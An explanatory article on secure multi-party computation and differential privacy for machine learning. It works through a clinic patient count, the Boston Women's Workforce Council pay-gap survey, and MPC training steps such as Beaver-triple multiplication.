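# Secure multi-party computation and differential privacy in machine learning: who is protected, and from what

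## What secure computation and differential privacy each promise

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) and differential privacy (DP) are two methods for getting results out of confidential data. MPC is a family of cryptographic protocols that let several parties compute an agreed function of their private inputs and learn nothing beyond its output. Cryptographers worked out its general theory in the 1980s and also call it secure function evaluation. A randomized computation is differentially private if adding or removing one unit of data changes the probability of any output only within a set bound. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced DP in 2006. Both methods are useful in machine learning because the records needed to train a good model, such as patient files, wages or typed messages, are often held by several organisations that may not share them with one another, and a model trained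 on them can later reveal some of them.

In such a computation, data owners supply the data, computing servers run the protocol, and recipients get the result. One party can hold several of these roles, as a hospital does when it contributes patient records to a joint study, runs one of the machines and reads the findings. *Distributed Machine Learning and the Semblance of Trust* (Usynin, Ziller and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes input privacy, which protects the data from those who take part in or run the computation, from output privacy, which protects the data from those who see the result. MPC provides only input privacy, and DP provides only output privacy.

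To illustrate both techniques, suppose three clinics want to know how many patients they have in total with a certain diagnosis. Clinic A has 12, clinic B has 30 and clinic C has 18, and none wants to reveal its own count to anyone.

### An imaginary trusted party

The problem would be easy to solve if all three clinics trusted the same outsider. Each would tell the outsider its number, the outsider would announce 60, and nobody would learn anything else. Usually no such person exists, but the definition of security for MPC is based on imagining one. *Secure Multiparty Computation for Privacy-Preserving Data Mining* (Lindell and Pinkas, 2009) gives the standard definition, under which a protocol is secure if no adversary can do more harm in a real run, where the parties exchange messages among themselves, than in an imaginary run with an incorruptible outsider.

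To prove that a protocol meets this standard, cryptographers construct an algorithm called a simulator. It receives only what the adversary's parties would have in the imaginary run, which is their own inputs and outputs, and produces a fake record of the messages they would have received in the real one. If no efficient test can tell the fake record from a genuine one, those parties learn nothing from the genuine messages beyond what their inputs and outputs already reveal.

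The comparison also covers harms that a list of forbidden acts might miss. Lindell and Pinkas give the example of a sealed auction. With some encryption schemes, a bidder who cannot read a rival's encrypted bid of $100 may still be able to turn it into a valid encryption of $101, and so win without learning the rival's bid. This could not happen with the imaginary outsider, because every bidder hands over a number before seeing anything, so a secure protocol must prevent it too.

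For the clinics' sum, a protocol that meets the standard needs only addition. It uses secret sharing, which splits a value into random-looking pieces that reveal nothing unless enough of them are combined. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits of any sum are kept. To share its value, 12, clinic A draws two random numbers between 0 and 99, here 45 and 80. It then chooses 87 as the third, because the three add up to 212, which is 12 modulo 100. It sends one piece to each of three computing servers. The other clinics do the same, and each server adds up the pieces it receives.

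| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 45 | 80 | 87 | 12 |
| Clinic B | 61 | 22 | 47 | 30 |
| Clinic C | 5 | 90 | 23 | 18 |
| Server's total | 11 | 92 | 57 | 60 |

The servers publish 11, 92 and 57, and anyone can add these modulo 100 to get 60. Server 1 received 45 from clinic A, but it would have been just as likely to receive 45 if clinic A had 3 patients or 99. If servers 1 and 2 pool what they hold, they can compute that clinic A's first two pieces add up to 25 modulo 100, but the missing piece is equally likely to be any of a hundred values, and each would give a different patient count. More computing power would not help them. All three servers together can recover every clinic's count. The collusion threshold, the largest number of parties that can pool what they see without breaking the guarantee, is therefore two of the three servers.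 (The modulus has to be larger than any total the clinics might reach, and real systems use a far larger one.) Engineers call this kind of sum secure aggregation when the inputs are model updates instead of patient counts.

So far the servers have followed the protocol, though they may have tried to learn from what they saw. Cryptographers call such parties semi-honest, and they call a party malicious if it may deviate from the protocol. A malicious server 2 could announce 97 instead of 92, which would change the total to 65 without anyone noticing. Protocols that withstand malicious parties add checks such as zero-knowledge proofs, with which a party shows that it did its step correctly without revealing the data it used. These checks require extra work, and they can't stop a party from lying about its own data. Clinic C could report 0 to the imaginary outsider just as easily as it could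 share out 0 among the three servers. Lindell and Pinkas list this substitution of inputs among the acts that their definition has to allow.

Semi-honest parties can still collude, and Lindell and Pinkas found published protocols that got this wrong. They describe a more efficient way to add the parties' numbers. The first party adds a random number to its own and passes the result to the second, which adds its number and passes the new total on. This continues around the circle until the total returns to the first party, which subtracts the random number. With four or more parties, this is safe as long as no parties share what they have seen. But any party's two neighbours can together find its number by subtracting the message it received from the message it sent.

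The number of colluders a protocol can withstand determines what else it can guarantee. Lindell and Pinkas summarise general results that hold for any function and against malicious parties. If fewer than a third of the parties are corrupt, everyone gets the correct output, and no corrupt party can get it while denying it to the others. The same guarantees are possible with fewer than half corrupt if the parties have a broadcast channel, which ensures that everyone receives the same message. With half or more corrupt, the inputs can stay secret only if certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, and the corrupt parties may learn the output and quit before the others receive it. These conditions concern people and institutions as much as mathematics, so three servers under one administrator in one company's data centre have no meaningful threshold.

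The requirement to reveal "nothing beyond the output" also rules out leaks that are easy to miss. Suppose two parties want to know only whether their two numbers are equal, and they compare them securely digit by digit, stopping at the first difference. Each comparison is secure, but both parties learn how many leading digits they share from where the process stops. Or suppose two hospitals look for patients they share by publishing a code for each name, computed with a hash function that always gives the same name the same code. Either hospital can run a list of common names through the function and match the codes to recover much of the other's list. Lindell and Pinkas include both among the errors they found in the literature.

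### What the exact answer gives away

The protocol has worked as promised, and the clinics have their total of 60. The following week, one new patient registers at clinic B, and the clinics run the protocol again and get 61. Anyone who sees both totals and knows who joined can infer that person's diagnosis, even though no server has seen any clinic's count.

Lindell and Pinkas give the example of two people who compute the average of their salaries. The protocol reveals only the average, but if one of them earns 70,000 and the average is 65,000, that person can work out that the other earns 60,000. Likewise, clinics A and B could together subtract their counts of 12 and 30 from the total of 60 and learn that clinic C has 18. Neither inference violates the definition of MPC, because the imaginary outsider would have announced the same average and total.

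Baccarini, Blanton and Zou (2022), in *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output*, observe that the usual threat models for MPC ignore what the output reveals about the inputs, even though the protocols have become fast enough for commercial products. An average reveals less about each participant as more people take part, but how much less depends on the function, the number of inputs and what the recipient already knows, none of which the protocol controls. When the parties agree to train a model on all their records, the output contains much more information than a single number. Lindell and Pinkas ask whether a decision tree trained on hospital records is safe to publish, but for most of their survey they assume that such outputs are safe or essential.

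### A limit on what one record can change

DP addresses exactly the step from 60 to 61. Call two datasets neighbouring if one contains a single unit of data that the other lacks, and let M be a randomized computation. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Epsilon (ε) bounds the ratio between the two probabilities, and delta (δ) is a small additive allowance on that bound. When δ = 0, the guarantee is called "pure" DP. The bound applies in both directions because D and D′ can be swapped. The exact count fails the test for every epsilon because the output 61 has probability 1 with the new patient and probability 0 without, and no finite multiple of 0 equals 1. Any computation that meets the definition and still depends on the data must use randomness.

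The amount of randomness needed depends on the function's sensitivity, the most its value can differ between neighbouring datasets. *Distributed Private Data Analysis* (Beimel, Nissim and Omri, 2008) restates the classic method, which is to add to the function's value a random number from the Laplace distribution with scale λ equal to the sensitivity divided by epsilon. This distribution has the density exp(−|y|/λ)/(2λ), which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. A count of patients has sensitivity 1, so for the clinics at epsilon 1 the scale is also 1.

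Suppose the published figure is 62.4. If the true count is 60, without the patient, the noise was 2.4, which has a density proportional to e^−2.4. If the true count is 61, with the patient, the noise was 1.4, which has a density proportional to e^−1.4. The published figure is therefore e times, or about 2.7 times, as likely with the patient as without. No published figure can give stronger evidence about whether the patient was counted. Figures between 60 and 61 give weaker evidence, and 60.5 gives none because it is equally likely in both cases.

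The noise exceeds k times its scale with probability e^−k, so at epsilon 1 the published figure is within 3 of the true figure about 95% of the time. This error is the same whether the clinics have 60 patients or 60,000, so DP suits large datasets much better than small ones. For a function with many outputs, such as the update that a training example contributes to a model, sensitivity has no natural limit and the designer has to impose one, as DP-SGD does.

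The sensitivity of 1 assumes that each patient appears in only one clinic's count. If one person may visit all three clinics and appear in each count, the sensitivity is 3 and the noise has to triple. Duplicates also inflate the sum. Brandão and Peralta's *Privacy-Enhancing Cryptography to Complement Differential Privacy* gives an example in which one hospital has 428 patients aged 61 or over with a diagnosis and another has 632, but only 660 of them are different people, so adding the two counts overshoots by about 61%.

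The guarantee thus depends partly on the privacy unit, which is what counts as one piece of data. It can be a record, a person, or everything a person did on one day. Definitions also differ on which datasets count as neighbours. *Quantifying identifiability to choose and audit ε in differentially private deep learning* (Bernau, Keller and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the "unbounded" form above, in which a record appears or disappears, from a "bounded" form, in which one record replaces another. An epsilon for one form does not carry over unchanged to the other.

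### Epsilon as a limit on belief

Few people have a feeling for whether an epsilon of 2 is good protection. It helps to convert the number into what an attacker can come to believe. Take an attacker who knows every record in the dataset except whether one person, the target, is in it. By Bayes' rule the attacker multiplies the prior odds by the ratio between the probability of the published output with the target and its probability without. Pure DP keeps that ratio at or below e^ε. At epsilon 1, even odds of 1 to 1 can rise to 2.7 to 1 at most, which is a certainty of 73%. At epsilon 2 they can rise to 7.4 to 1, or 88%. In general a prior probability p can rise no higher than

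p / (p + (1 − p)·e^−ε).

Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, prove that for pure DP this limit, together with the matching lower one, is equivalent to the definition. A mechanism that keeps every such attacker's belief within the limits satisfies DP, and the reverse. For the clinic count, the conversion looks like this:

| Epsilon | Laplace scale | Count is within (95% of the time) | Highest belief from a prior of 50% | Highest belief from a prior of 10% |
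|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 30 | 52% | 11% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 73% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 88% | 45% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 99% | 94% |

The bottom row matters most in practice. Damien Desfontaines, in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, uses the same figure to warn that at epsilon 5 an attacker can go from a 10% suspicion to 94% certainty. The guarantee still holds formally, but it would give little protection to a person who relied on it.

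In machine learning, this bound most directly addresses membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. Bernau and colleagues reproduce the usual formal test. Someone trains a model on a random sample of records, then flips a coin to decide whether the attacker gets a record from the training data or a fresh one from the same population. The attacker has to say which it was, and random guessing is right 50% of the time. This attacker knows much less than the one in the belief calculation, who has both candidate datasets, and Bernau and colleagues prove that a guarantee against the better-informed attacker also holds against the less-informed one. For the clinics at epsilon 1, an attacker who guesses 61 whenever the published figure is above 60.5 will be right about 70% of the time, a little under the ceiling of 73%.

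A positive delta weakens the guarantee more than descriptions often suggest. Kazan and colleagues show that (ε, δ)-DP is slightly weaker than pure DP that holds with probability 1 − δ. The limit on how much the output can change someone's belief still applies, but its chance of failing is larger than delta. In their example, employees answer a survey about their manager, who gets noisy totals at epsilon 0.1 and delta one in ten million. If the manager thought it 50% likely that a certain employee had complained, then with at least 99% probability the manager's belief after reading the totals is still between 48% and 52%.

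Delta has to be very small for another reason. A program that prints one of 10,000 records, chosen at random, satisfies the formula with epsilon 0 and delta 1/10,000, yet it exposes somebody's full record every time it runs.

The belief bounds cover only what an attacker learns because of one person's data, which leaves out some of what people would call a privacy loss. In a standard example repeated by Kazan and colleagues, a study establishes that smoking causes lung cancer, and an insurer then thinks worse of every smoker's prospects, including those of smokers who took no part. DP is not meant to prevent this, since learning such facts is the purpose of the study. Learning about a population is harder to separate from learning about one person when records depend on one another. With a contagious disease, for example, one person's infection is evidence about the rest of the household.

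Researchers are still extending this way of reading epsilon. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) supplies some of the missing bounds for the case, common in practice, where one record replaces another and delta is positive. In *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (2026), an agency states how large a shift in odds it will tolerate for each prior an adversary might hold, then chooses epsilon to fit. For example, the agency may accept a tenfold rise in odds that start at 0.1, because the resulting odds are still no more than one.

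A claim that a product "uses differential privacy" means little until the vendor states epsilon, delta and the privacy unit. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, addresses such claims. It gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone, which no finite amount of noise can guarantee.

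### What happens to the guarantee after release

Once a result is out, its recipients can do what they like with it, and DP has two properties that say what follows.

The guarantee is immune to post-processing. If the clinics publish 62.4, anyone may round it to 62, combine it with census data or feed it into a forecast, and the bound on what the figure reveals about one patient does not change, as long as nobody goes back to the raw records. This is because whatever a recipient computes from the output is a function of that output, and each result of the function corresponds to a set S in the definition, for which the inequality already holds. The same applies to a model trained with DP, so its owner can publish it and let strangers query it without limit, without increasing epsilon.

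The other property is composition, which means that each new release from the same data weakens the guarantee. If two computations draw their noise independently, the probability of seeing both outputs is the product of the separate probabilities, so the ratios multiply and the epsilons add. If the clinics publish their count at epsilon 1 this week and again next week, a patient who was there both times has a guarantee of epsilon 2, and the attacker's ceiling rises from 73% to 88%. An attacker with a hundred noisy versions of the same count could average away almost all of the noise.

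Adding up the epsilons of successive releases gives a pessimistic total. If one accepts a small delta, better theorems give a lower total for the same releases. Kazan and colleagues consider a series of queries at epsilon 0.05 each and an attacker who starts at even odds. With the same noise, the bound on the attacker's belief passes 80% after 28 queries under simple addition and after 96 under the tightest known theorem.

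Composition also shows why the privacy unit matters, since a daily budget by itself doesn't show how protection weakens over time. Kazan and colleagues describe a service that publishes statistics every day, with a small budget that protects one day of a user's data, but whose subscribers stay for a year. The upper bound on the probability an attacker can assign to someone being a subscriber starts at 50%, reaches 83% after a week and 96% after a month, and exceeds 99% after 58 days. These bounds assume the attacker knows every other subscriber, so a real attacker would probably learn less.

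### Who sees the data before the noise

In "central" DP, the standard arrangement, all data owners give their raw data to a trusted curator, a single party that adds noise before publishing. DP limits what recipients can learn from the curator's publications, but it does not hide the raw data from the curator, an employee who browses the database, or an intruder who copies it. NIST's *Threat Models for Differential Privacy* discusses the case of a hacked server, in which DP offers no protection.

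No curator is needed if every data owner adds noise before sending anything. This is called "local" DP, and its oldest form is a survey technique called randomized response. Desfontaines illustrates it with a survey about illegal drug use. Each respondent flips a coin in private. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again and say yes for heads and no for tails. A drug user says yes 75% of the time and anyone else 25% of the time, so a user is three times as likely to say yes. That is pure DP with an epsilon of about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3), and the guarantee holds against everyone, including whoever runs the survey. The survey can still estimate how common drug use is. If 400 of 1,000 people say yes, about 250 of those answers came from the second coin. The other 150 came from the roughly 500 people who answered truthfully, which gives an estimate of 30%.

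Local DP makes results less accurate. In that survey, the estimated number of drug users has a standard error of about 27 people. A trusted curator with the same epsilon would add a single draw of Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 1.3. The gap grows with the square root of the number of respondents because each one adds noise. Apple uses local DP to find out which emojis are popular, but NIST notes that the results are useful only for the most popular ones.

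### How to compute, and what to compute

Lindell and Pinkas draw the boundary between the two fields by noting that MPC deals with how to compute a function securely, and not with "whether the functionality should be computed in the first place". They regard the two questions as complementary, since one has to decide that an output is safe and then compute it without revealing anything else. DP gives a precise answer to what is safe to compute, but does not address who handles the data during the computation.

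Researchers had taken both routes before anyone defined DP. Two papers from 2000, "Privacy-Preserving Data Mining" and "Privacy Preserving Data Mining", both describe ways to learn a decision tree, which classifies cases by applying a series of tests.

In *Privacy Preserving Data Mining*, Lindell and Pinkas use secure computation to let two parties with confidential databases build almost exactly the decision tree that their combined data would give, without either seeing the other's records. Running the whole algorithm inside a general MPC protocol would have been far too slow, so each party does most of the counting on its own records. Only the step that chooses the tree's next question runs under cryptography, with the parties holding random shares that add up to each intermediate value. But the protocol assumes semi-honest parties, and Lindell and Pinkas concede that even a protocol against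 malicious ones could not stop a party from entering an empty database and so obtaining a tree of the other's data alone. The protocol also doesn't limit what the tree reveals about the people in the databases.

In Agrawal and Srikant's *Privacy-Preserving Data Mining*, each person adds random noise to values such as their age or salary before sharing them, as in randomized response. The recipient cannot recover any individual's value but knows how the noise was distributed, and can estimate the distribution of true values by starting with a uniform guess and repeatedly updating it with Bayes' rule. In the paper's tests, this method recovered the shapes of the original distributions from noisy data that looked nothing like them, and the resulting decision trees were about as accurate as trees trained on the unaltered data.

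They did not guarantee privacy in unlucky cases. They measured privacy by the width of the range in which a true value probably lies. Noise spread evenly between −50 and +50 years scores well by that measure, because an observer can place an age with 95% confidence only within a range of 95 years. But a person who reports an age of 130 reveals that they are at least 80. DP excludes such noise because it requires the bound to hold for every possible output, including rare and revealing ones.

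Beimel and colleagues study the two questions together, calling them "how" and "what" in their paper's subtitle. The natural recipe, they write, is to choose a differentially private analysis as if a trusted party would run it, then replace that party with an MPC protocol. They asked whether designing both at once could save work, since MPC hides more than DP requires. For a count of yes-or-no answers from n people, the result depends on the acceptable error. If an error of around the square root of n is acceptable, the participants can each add their own noise without an MPC protocol. If the count must be more accurate than that and the protocol may take only a few rounds of messages, they found no saving over the recipe, at least for protocols that do not rely on hard mathematical problems.

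## A wage survey among Boston employers

The Boston Women's Workforce Council, a partnership between the city's mayor and local employers, uses MPC to measure the gap between men's and women's pay in Greater Boston. The calculation is a sum, like the clinics' count of patients, but it covers more than a hundred thousand employees. The council publishes the results without DP.

US government figures on the pay gap come from surveys in which people report their own earnings. The council wanted figures from payroll records, but employers had good reasons to keep these private, since they can embarrass a company, help someone sue it, or show competitors what it pays. Lapets, Jansen and colleagues report in *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities* that at first no third party would take the risk of receiving the raw salaries. Christina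 Knowles, an executive director of the council, said it had spent "more than a year brainstorming with global experts" before it met the Boston University researchers who offered a solution.

### Masking the payroll figures

Each employer first adds up its own records, so a person's salary leaves the company only as part of a total. For the 2017 round, employers filled in a template modelled on a form that most companies already file with the federal government (Boston Women's Workforce Council, 2018). The template covered annual pay, cash bonuses and length of service, broken down by gender, race and job category.

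Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues describe the protocol in *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application* (2016). The council creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a private key, which only the council can use to decrypt it. For every number in the spreadsheet, the employer's web browser draws a random mask and adds it to the number. The browser then encrypts the mask with the council's public key and sends it to the university with the masked number. The university adds up the masked numbers from all employers. The council downloads that total and the encrypted masks, decrypts the masks, and subtracts their sum from the masked total to get the true total.

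This is secret sharing with two pieces, the mask and the masked number. Here is an invented example with three employers, in thousands of dollars and modulo 1,000:

| | True figure (employer only) | Mask (council) | Masked figure (university) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 420 | 731 | 151 |
| Employer B | 150 | 962 | 112 |
| Employer C | 310 | 205 | 515 |
| Total modulo 1,000 | 880 | 898 | 778 |

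The council subtracts 898 from 778, gets −120, and adds 1,000 to reach 880. Lapets and colleagues give 2^64 as an example of a modulus suitable for real use.

The researchers had considered passing a running total around a circle of participants, the protocol that Lindell and Pinkas pointed out is weak against colluding neighbours. The researchers rejected it because every employer would have had to stay online, perhaps for weeks, and a single correction would have meant starting again. With the masks, an employer can paste in its figures, close the browser, and resubmit later if it finds a mistake. The researchers also rejected an existing service with three servers, because its operators were outside the United States and American employers might not have known what legal remedy they had if the operators colluded.

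### Who is protected, and on what condition

The protocol protects employers and their staff from the university, the council and the other employers. The university holds masked numbers that look random, so an intruder who copied its database would learn nothing about anyone's pay. The council sees the masks and the grand total. Each employer sees only its own figures and the published tables.

This protection depends on the university and the council not pooling their data. If the university gave the council employer A's masked figure of 151, the council could subtract the mask of 731 and recover 420. The collusion threshold is therefore one of the two parties. Lapets and colleagues argue that neither has a reason to collude, since both want the survey to succeed and holding raw payroll data would expose them to legal liability. Some employers still insisted that both sign a non-disclosure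 agreement. The researchers thought a "non-collusion agreement" with civil penalties would have served those employers better.

The protocol also assumes that both parties are semi-honest. The university's server delivers the web page that masks the figures, so a malicious operator could replace it with one that sends them unmasked. The researchers made their code public for outsiders to inspect, but a payroll clerk would probably not notice a changed page.

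### What the survey found

About 40 employers contributed wage data to the first round of the survey in 2015. In the 2016 round, women earned 77 cents on average for every dollar men earned (Boston Women's Workforce Council, 2017). The later figures below come from the council's reports, including its *Annual Report 2021* (2021) and *2023 Annual Report* (2023), and from Boston University's *Gender Wage Gap in Greater Boston Narrows* (2026).

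| Round | Employers | Employees | Gap per dollar, without bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 69 | about 112,600 | 23 cents |
| 2017 | 114 | 166,705 | 24 cents |
| 2019 | 123 | 136,437 | 30 cents |
| 2021 | 134 | 155,925 | 30 cents |
| 2023 | 103 | 165,475 | 21 cents |
| 2025 | 101 | about 125,000 | 12 cents |

With bonuses included, the 2025 gap was 18 cents. All these figures compare the average woman with the average man, whatever their jobs. They cover only employers that volunteered, and the group changes from round to round. In 2023 eight healthcare employers supplied half the records, so one large hospital group joining or leaving could shift the result noticeably.

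Neha Gondal, the sociologist who analysed the 2025 data with the council's staff, attributed part of the improvement to a fall in men's pay, but the data could not explain the fall. MPC makes such questions harder to answer because the council cannot follow an employer from one round to the next. The council's 2021 report says that a more detailed analysis would require changes to the confidentiality rules.

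Mistakes are also hard to trace. In 2016 about 7% of the salaries were missing from the figures by race. The council did not know which employers had left them out and could not ask, so it published no pay gaps by race that year. For 2017 it added an "unreported" category to the template and was able to compare pay by race. Black women earned 52 cents, and Hispanic women 49 cents, for every dollar a white man earned.

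The Boston University researchers had a different problem in March 2018, when nine companies used a version of the software to add up their spending with minority-owned businesses. One company's figure exceeded the software's limit of about 4.3 billion. The researchers switched to a larger modulus during the session without unmasking anything. As Lapets and colleagues acknowledge, this still revealed that the company's figure was over the limit, though anyone could have inferred that from its public earnings reports.

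### Reading the tables backwards

All these protections end at publication, as they did for the clinics. Two invented examples show what a reader could work out from wage tables.

Suppose the survey has a category for female technicians of a certain ethnicity, and the participating employers have only one such employee among them. The table gives the category's average pay as $90,000, which is her salary. Leaving that line out may not hide it. If the table also shows that all 12 female technicians average $80,000 and the 11 from other groups average $79,091, a reader can subtract the 11 technicians' total pay of about $870,000 from the full group's $960,000 to get her salary.

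Suppose only two employers have any women in craft jobs. The table reports 50 women with an average salary of $64,000, or $3.2 million in all. One employer knows that it has 40 of them and pays them $2.4 million in all. It subtracts and learns that its competitor has 10 women in these jobs at an average of $80,000, even though the protocol has worked perfectly. Employers had refused to share payroll data partly to prevent this kind of discovery.

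To guard against such cases, the project's software would not release a total until at least five employers had submitted data. This minimum applied to the whole survey, so a single line of the table could still depend on fewer employers. The masks make that hard to detect, because a masked zero looks like any other masked number. To count the employers behind each line, the software would need an extra field from each employer, set to 1 if the employer has anyone in that category and 0 if not. It would have to add up these fields under masks too.

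The council required at least eight companies for each industry figure it published, and in 2021 the qualifying industries accounted for only 46% of the records. In 2023 the council also merged small racial groups and left out employees whose inclusion might have identified them. But the eight-company rule does not account for company size. Healthcare qualified in 2023 with exactly eight employers, and if one were much larger than the other seven combined, the published healthcare average would be close to that employer's own.

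The survey did not add noise. The Boston University researchers left differential privacy for future work in 2016, and the council's later accounts of its method mention grouping and removal but no noise. Some of the survey's averages are very precise. The 2023 report gives the average base pay of 438 non-binary employees as $77,660.43, from which anyone can work out their combined pay to within about two dollars. That is harmless if they are spread over many employers, but if nearly all of them worked for one company, that company could calculate what the few others earned.

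### Whether the survey needed noise

Publishing the main result exactly seems reasonable. The council publishes a limited set of averages every two years, in a format the employers know before they submit data, and most of the averages cover large groups. The 2023 survey included about 99,000 women. To work out one woman's salary from their average, an attacker would need the total pay of all the others, which is spread across about a hundred employers. Even a salary of $500,000 would raise the average by only about $4.

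Noise to protect individual employees would have had little effect on the average for all women. If the council counted any salary above $500,000 as $500,000 and added Laplace noise at epsilon 1 to the women's total, the noise would usually change their average by a few dollars, and by more than $15 only one time in twenty. It would distort the averages of small categories much more. The 2023 survey had only about 110 women in craft jobs, and the same noise would change their average by more than $13,000 one time in twenty. A lower cap on craft salaries would reduce the error, but each woman also appears in the tables by race and industry, and the epsilons of all those tables add up.

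Employers wanted protection for themselves as well as for their staff, which would require much more noise. The privacy unit would then be everything one employer submits. The eight healthcare employers in 2023 averaged about 10,000 employees each. Suppose one of them employs 7,000 women at an average of $90,000, for a total of $630 million. Noise large enough to hide whether that employer took part, again at epsilon 1, would shift the average for all women by more than $19,000 one time in twenty, when the pay gap the survey set out to measure was $24,000. With only about a hundred employers of very unequal size, employer-level DP would have made the survey nearly useless, so the council had little choice but to rely on large groups and minimum numbers.

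That judgment would change if the council let people ask their own questions of the data. Someone could request the average for all employers, then the average for all employers outside one suburb. If only one employer is based in that suburb, comparing the two averages would reveal its figures. Finer categories would produce more lines with one employee or two employers. Frequent surveys would also be risky, because comparing one week's totals with the next would expose a newly added employer, just as it exposed the clinics' new patient. Comparing totals two years apart reveals less, because pay changes everywhere and many employers come and go. The Boston survey motivated Baccarini and colleagues' study of average salaries, which also examines how much repeated calculations on overlapping groups disclose.

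Massachusetts has since built a system that does let people ask their own questions. A 2024 state law requires larger employers to submit copies of their federal workforce forms. With the council and Boston University as partners, the state collected 3,014 of these forms from private employers in 2025, covering more than 816,000 employees. The forms contained no pay data. Anyone can filter the results on a public dashboard or download them. The *2025 Massachusetts Workforce Data Report & Dashboard* (Massachusetts Executive Office of Labor and Workforce Development, 2025) lists both MPC and "differential privacy techniques" among the safeguards, as does the Commonwealth of Massachusetts (2026) for the following year's edition.

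### A census office already has the data

MPC was useful in Boston because no one held all the payroll records or was willing to. A census office, by contrast, collects everyone's answers itself. Lindell and Pinkas, whose survey is mainly about data divided among several parties, treat the release of statistical data as a separate problem, in which the holder must first modify the data so that it compromises no one's privacy. Secure computation is of little help to a census office because the privacy risk comes from the tables the office publishes.

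The office could split its database among several servers, which would make the data harder for an intruder or a curious employee to get at. But it would still publish the same tables, and if a village had only one resident over 90, a line in those tables would still describe that person. To protect that resident, the office has to change what it publishes, by merging categories, leaving out lines or adding noise.

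## One model trained on encrypted records from several owners

Money launderers avoid detection by moving money from bank to bank, so a model that recognises them has to learn from several banks' records, but no bank may show its customers' transactions to a competitor. Zheng, Popa and colleagues (2019) report in *Helen* that two large North American banks described this problem to them. A healthcare provider told them it wanted to predict where flu would break out so that it could send vaccination vans there, but the patient data belonged to seven medical organisations that could not share it with one another.

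The Boston survey needed only sums, which are almost free with secret sharing. Training a model also takes multiplications and comparisons, millions of them, on numbers that nobody may see. In a common arrangement, each owner splits its records into shares once, sends one share to each of two or three computing servers, and can then go offline while the servers train the model. (Researchers often call the shared records "encrypted", although splitting a number into shares involves no key.)

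### One training step

Logistic regression is a simple model that predicts, for example, whether a patient will fall ill. It has one weight for each feature of a record, such as age or blood pressure, and a constant. To learn from one patient, a computer goes through four steps, which Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues (2025), in *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC*, set out for MPC:

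1. Multiply each feature by its weight, and add up the products and the constant to get a score.
2. Turn the score into a probability between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−score).
3. Subtract the true label, which is 1 if the patient fell ill and 0 if not, to get the error.
4. Multiply the error by each feature to get the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the error. (For the constant, the gradient is the error itself.)

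The computer then subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, in practice after averaging the gradients of a batch of examples. A neural network has several layers of similar calculations, and the computer works backwards through them to find the gradient.

In MPC the servers go through the same steps, but each holds only shares of the features, labels and weights. They can subtract the label and update the weights without exchanging messages, because each server can add its own shares, subtract them, or multiply them by a public constant. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug--Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) points out that servers can therefore compute any linear function with public coefficients without communicating.

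The score and the gradient are harder because they multiply one secret number by another. If server 1 holds x₁ and y₁ and server 2 holds x₂ and y₂, the product (x₁ + x₂)(y₁ + y₂) includes x₁y₂ and x₂y₁, which neither server can calculate alone. The standard solution is a Beaver triple, named after the cryptographer Donald Beaver. A dealer draws random numbers a and b, calculates c = a·b, and gives each server a share of all three. The servers then publish e = a − x and f = b − y. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SecDVA*, give the formula for the product:

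x·y = c − e·b − f·a + e·f

Since e and f are now public, the right-hand side never multiplies two secrets, and each server can work out its part from its own shares. Here is an invented example that multiplies 7 by 6, with two servers and arithmetic modulo 100:

| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 31 | 76 | 7 |
| y | 58 | 48 | 6 |
| a | 90 | 33 | 23 |
| b | 15 | 49 | 64 |
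| c = a·b | 44 | 28 | 72 |
| e = a − x (published) | 59 | 57 | 16 |
| f = b − y (published) | 57 | 1 | 58 |
| x·y | 12 | 30 | 42 |

Server 1 calculates 44 − 16·15 − 58·90 + 16·58 = −4,488, which is 12 modulo 100. Server 2 leaves out the term e·f, which must count only once, and gets 28 − 16·49 − 58·33 = −2,670, which is 30 modulo 100. The two results are shares of 42, and the servers can use them in the next calculation without adding them.

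Nobody can learn anything about x from the published 16 alone, because a was equally likely to be any number from 0 to 99. But each triple can be used only once, because if the servers masked another value with the same a, the difference between the two published numbers would be the difference between the two secrets. Training therefore uses a very large number of triples. The dealer can prepare them before any data arrives and learns nothing from doing so, unless it colludes with a server. A colluding dealer knows that a is 23, so it can subtract the published 16 to find that x is 7. Two servers can also generate triples without a dealer, but this takes more computation and communication.

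### Fractions, comparisons and softmax

Shares are whole numbers, but weights and probabilities are fractions, so the servers use fixed-point numbers. For example, they store 0.75 as 0.75 × 2^16 = 49,152. Multiplying two such numbers gives a result that is 2^16 times too large, so the servers have to drop its last 16 binary digits.

Each server can make this cut on its own share without sending anything, but the result is occasionally wrong. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *VeilTune* that if the two shares wrap around the modulus in certain ways, the result is off by about four billion. This happens about once in two billion cuts for a product close to 1, and more often for larger products. A training step for a language model makes millions of these cuts. In their tests, about a tenth of the steps went wrong on the task with the shortest texts, and half on the task with the longest.

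To fix this, the servers check whether any entry of the gradient is larger than 10 while it is still split into secret shares. If one is, a secret bit cancels the whole update, and neither server learns which updates were cancelled. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the model reached 65.7% accuracy with this check and 52.7%, close to guessing, without it.

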